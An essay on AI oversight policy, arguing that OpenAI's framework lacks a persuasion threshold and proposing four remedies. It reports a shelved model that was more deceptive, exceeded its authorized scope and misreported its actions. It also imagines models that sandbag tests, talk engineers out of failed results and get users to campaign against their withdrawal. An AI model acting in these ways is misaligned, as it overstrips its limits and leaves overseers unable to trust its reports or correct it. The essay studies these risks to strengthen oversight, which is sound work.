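OpenAI has said much of this, though not about persuasion. In August 2026 it described three safeguards that reinforce each other: monitoring to detect worrying behavior, alignment to make harmful or unauthorized actions less likely, and security to limit what a model can access. It was also applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, partly to make its most capable models more honest about their actions and abilities.

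A defender of the removal could also argue from timing, though OpenAI does not appear to have done so publicly. Persuasive ability tends to rise with general ability, so a model that could talk experienced engineers out of their precautions would probably also be very good at hacking or AI research. If it crossed the threshold for either of those first, the safeguards required at that threshold would already be in place.

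The argument about aims can't show by itself that capability thresholds are unnecessary, because the same argument would mean OpenAI doesn't need one for hacking. OpenAI needs the hacking threshold partly because people might misuse a model, but it also uses the threshold to decide how closely to monitor the model itself. OpenAI requires its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or testing. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. A persuasion rating could likewise help OpenAI decide how far to rely on human overseers.

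### The release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorized and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

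This is good evidence for the reply. OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions, yet the company held back a major product because of both. It would presumably do the same if it found in testing that a model was manipulating users.

But a model could pass both tests and still be dangerously persuasive, because neither would measure its ability to persuade. It might stay within its instructions and report every action truthfully, yet be able to convince a manager to approve almost anything.

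The decision also required judgment. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Customers value persistence, so the people weighing the two might have decided differently. OpenAI counts a model as aligned only if there are "sufficiently minimal indications" of behavior such as deception, but it sets no numerical threshold.

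OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. The decision is therefore only weak evidence of what the company would do if there were less pressure and a rival were about to launch.

### What alignment tests can miss

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to expose misalignment. It acknowledges that each has limitations. For example, a model may recognize a test and behave differently than it would in real use. In September OpenAI updated Astra's system card to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

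Tests can also miss rare behavior. OpenAI has a method called Deployment Simulation for predicting how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A model that manipulated someone in 1 of every 400,000 messages would be at half that rate, but in a product that handles 500 million messages a day, it would do so 1,250 times a day.

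The most dangerous attempts might be much rarer than that, because few conversations involve someone who can widen a model's permissions or postpone its retirement. OpenAI has other tests that put models in unusual situations like these, but its testers have to think of each situation first.

Capability tests avoid part of this problem because testers can tell the model to be as persuasive as possible instead of waiting for it to try on its own. If it still can't mislead trained staff, its hidden inclinations are less worrying, at least where those staff are concerned. The company also learns not to rely on those staff alone if the model does mislead them. The result could still be wrong if the model deliberately did badly, which OpenAI studies as sandbagging.

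Monitoring may not make up for these gaps. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### People decide what the results mean

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 20 new models has a harmful aim and that alignment tests catch 90% of those. If staff always act on a failed test, 0.5% of new models will have a harmful aim and still get through. Now suppose that a misaligned model that fails a test can convince staff half the time that the test was faulty. The share rises to 2.75%, more than five times as high, even though the tests are just as accurate.

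A developer therefore can't tell how much protection its tests provide unless it knows how persuasive the model is or has rules that stop anyone from explaining away a failed test.

OpenAI's rules leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI calls the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold "holistic", based only partly on test scores. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, as well as the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

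A model could influence the evidence that group sees, even if it is unlikely to argue its case to the group directly. For example, an engineer might ask the model to help investigate why a test failed. The model might describe a plausible bug in the test, and the engineer might put that explanation in her report. Tests often have bugs, so the explanation is worth considering, but she would be wrong to accept it without having someone rerun the test.

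There is no sign that GPT-6.1 Astra tried anything like this. A model that did try would also have to fool everyone who independently checked the result, which gets harder as more people check.

OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. That would leave fewer people for a misaligned model to persuade. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI defenders, and a defender trained much like the model it monitors might share its faults.

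Better documentation could help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the shelving, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. If a safety case relied on human overseers, it should have to show that they could resist the model's arguments. A thorough safety case could then serve much of the purpose of a persuasion threshold. For now, though, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

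### Would a model cross another threshold first?

The argument about timing is most plausible for AI agents that work with engineers. To mislead a security engineer about a technical problem, a model probably has to understand security well, so it might be good enough at hacking to trigger the cybersecurity safeguards. Larger models are also somewhat more persuasive in experiments.

Persuasion doesn't always develop after other dangerous capabilities. A version of GPT-4o moved political opinions further in one experiment than elite debaters did in another, even though OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low in cybersecurity. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in other ways, and changing political opinions is not the same as misleading overseers.

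Training on users' approval could further separate persuasive ability from hacking ability. Suppose a company fine-tunes an older model as a companion and rewards replies that bring people back. The model might become much better at winning trust without getting better at hacking. OpenAI says a fine-tuned version of a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. A large increase in persuasive ability might count, but the company would have to test for it or notice it some other way.

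A model can also become more influential without further training. After a year of good advice from a model, a team may accept a recommendation that they would have checked carefully in the first week, even though the model's hacking score would be the same. A persuasion test before release would also miss this change, so critics who worry about long relationships with a model should ask for repeated tests after release.

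A companion model with little access to sensitive systems would have difficulty escaping by itself. It could more easily recruit helpers or get users to campaign against its withdrawal, neither of which necessarily requires hacking.

Even when a model crosses another threshold first, that threshold may not trigger safeguards against misalignment. Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only cybersecurity triggers them at the High level, so reaching High in biology would not.

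One way around the problem would be to limit general ability. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If persuasive ability closely followed general ability, such a limit would restrain it along with hacking and other abilities. But if ordinary changes in training can make a model much more persuasive, the limit could still allow a lot of manipulation.

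### Four remedies

OpenAI could address the objection without restoring its 2023 persuasion category. It could make persuasion a research category, add influence over people to its loss-of-control tiers, test models for manipulation before its staff use them, or change who can stop a model.

| Remedy | What it would measure | What it would trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research category for persuasion | How well a model can influence people, as tests improve | Reviews by the Safety Advisory Group, and public summaries where feasible | Researchers' time and paid participants |
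| Influence over people in the loss-of-control tiers | Whether a model can get people to weaken their control over it | A higher tier, and closer scrutiny of the remaining risk | Having to choose a cutoff before the tests are mature |
| Manipulation tests that also apply to internal use | How often a model convinces technical staff of something false | Safeguards before staff rely on the model | Staff would get new models later |
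| Decision rules that do not rest on one person's judgment | Nothing about the model | A halt when any one of several people objects | More unnecessary delays |

A research category would be the easiest to adopt, because OpenAI could start before anyone had a reliable test. It would not hold back a model by itself, but OpenAI could treat it like its category for undermining safeguards. If a model was High or Critical in any tracked category, its safeguards would then have to withstand whatever persuasive ability testers had found. OpenAI's leading models usually have such a rating already, so the requirement would affect them. The research need not be expensive. Paying 500 engineers $200 each to take part in a study would cost $100,000, which is little for a company that can afford to monitor its models so heavily.

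OpenAI could add persuasion to its loss-of-control tiers in a sentence or two, but the wording would matter. The current tiers combine deception with skill at long tasks. If persuasion were one more condition, a model would have to meet all of them to reach a higher tier, so persuasion would need to be enough by itself. For example, a model might reach Tier 2 if it convinced a quarter of trained reviewers to approve an action that their instructions forbade. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary at first. OpenAI says its legal framework and its Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, so it could use the same wording in both.

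Testing for manipulation before internal use would fill the gap in Google DeepMind's policy, which requires safeguards at its manipulation threshold only for external release. OpenAI could run such tests when it applies its Preparedness Framework, which already covers significant agents deployed only internally if those agents substantially advance the frontier of capability.

These tests would have to distinguish manipulation from good advice. Testers could do this by having the model argue for wrong answers, as in the experiments Levy and colleagues designed. Suppose reviewers approve an unsafe change 10% of the time by themselves and 35% of the time after the model argues for it. The 25-percentage-point increase measures how far the model can mislead them. A model that was convincing only when it was right would pass.

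New decision rules would probably help soonest, because they don't depend on measuring persuasion. They would work whether a model lied or told selected truths, and would also protect against executives who were too eager to launch. OpenAI already applies this principle to critical infrastructure, where it says more than one person should approve changes. But the chief executive can still release a model without the Safety Advisory Group's participation.

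Giving more people the power to stop a model makes it more likely that someone will stop a safe one by mistake. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of being wrongly persuaded to let a dangerous model continue, and a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If three people can each order a stop, the dangerous model continues 2.7% of the time, and at least one of them stops a safe model 5.9% of the time. With ten people, the dangerous model almost never continues, but a safe one is stopped 18% of the time. These figures again assume that people judge independently, so three people who never work with the model might be more useful than ten who use it every day.

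Outside assessors could provide some of that independence. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include procedures for resolving disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

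OpenAI's decision rules can't protect a government ministry that takes a model's advice, though. The ministry would need officials of its own who could reject that advice without first convincing the colleagues who relied on it.
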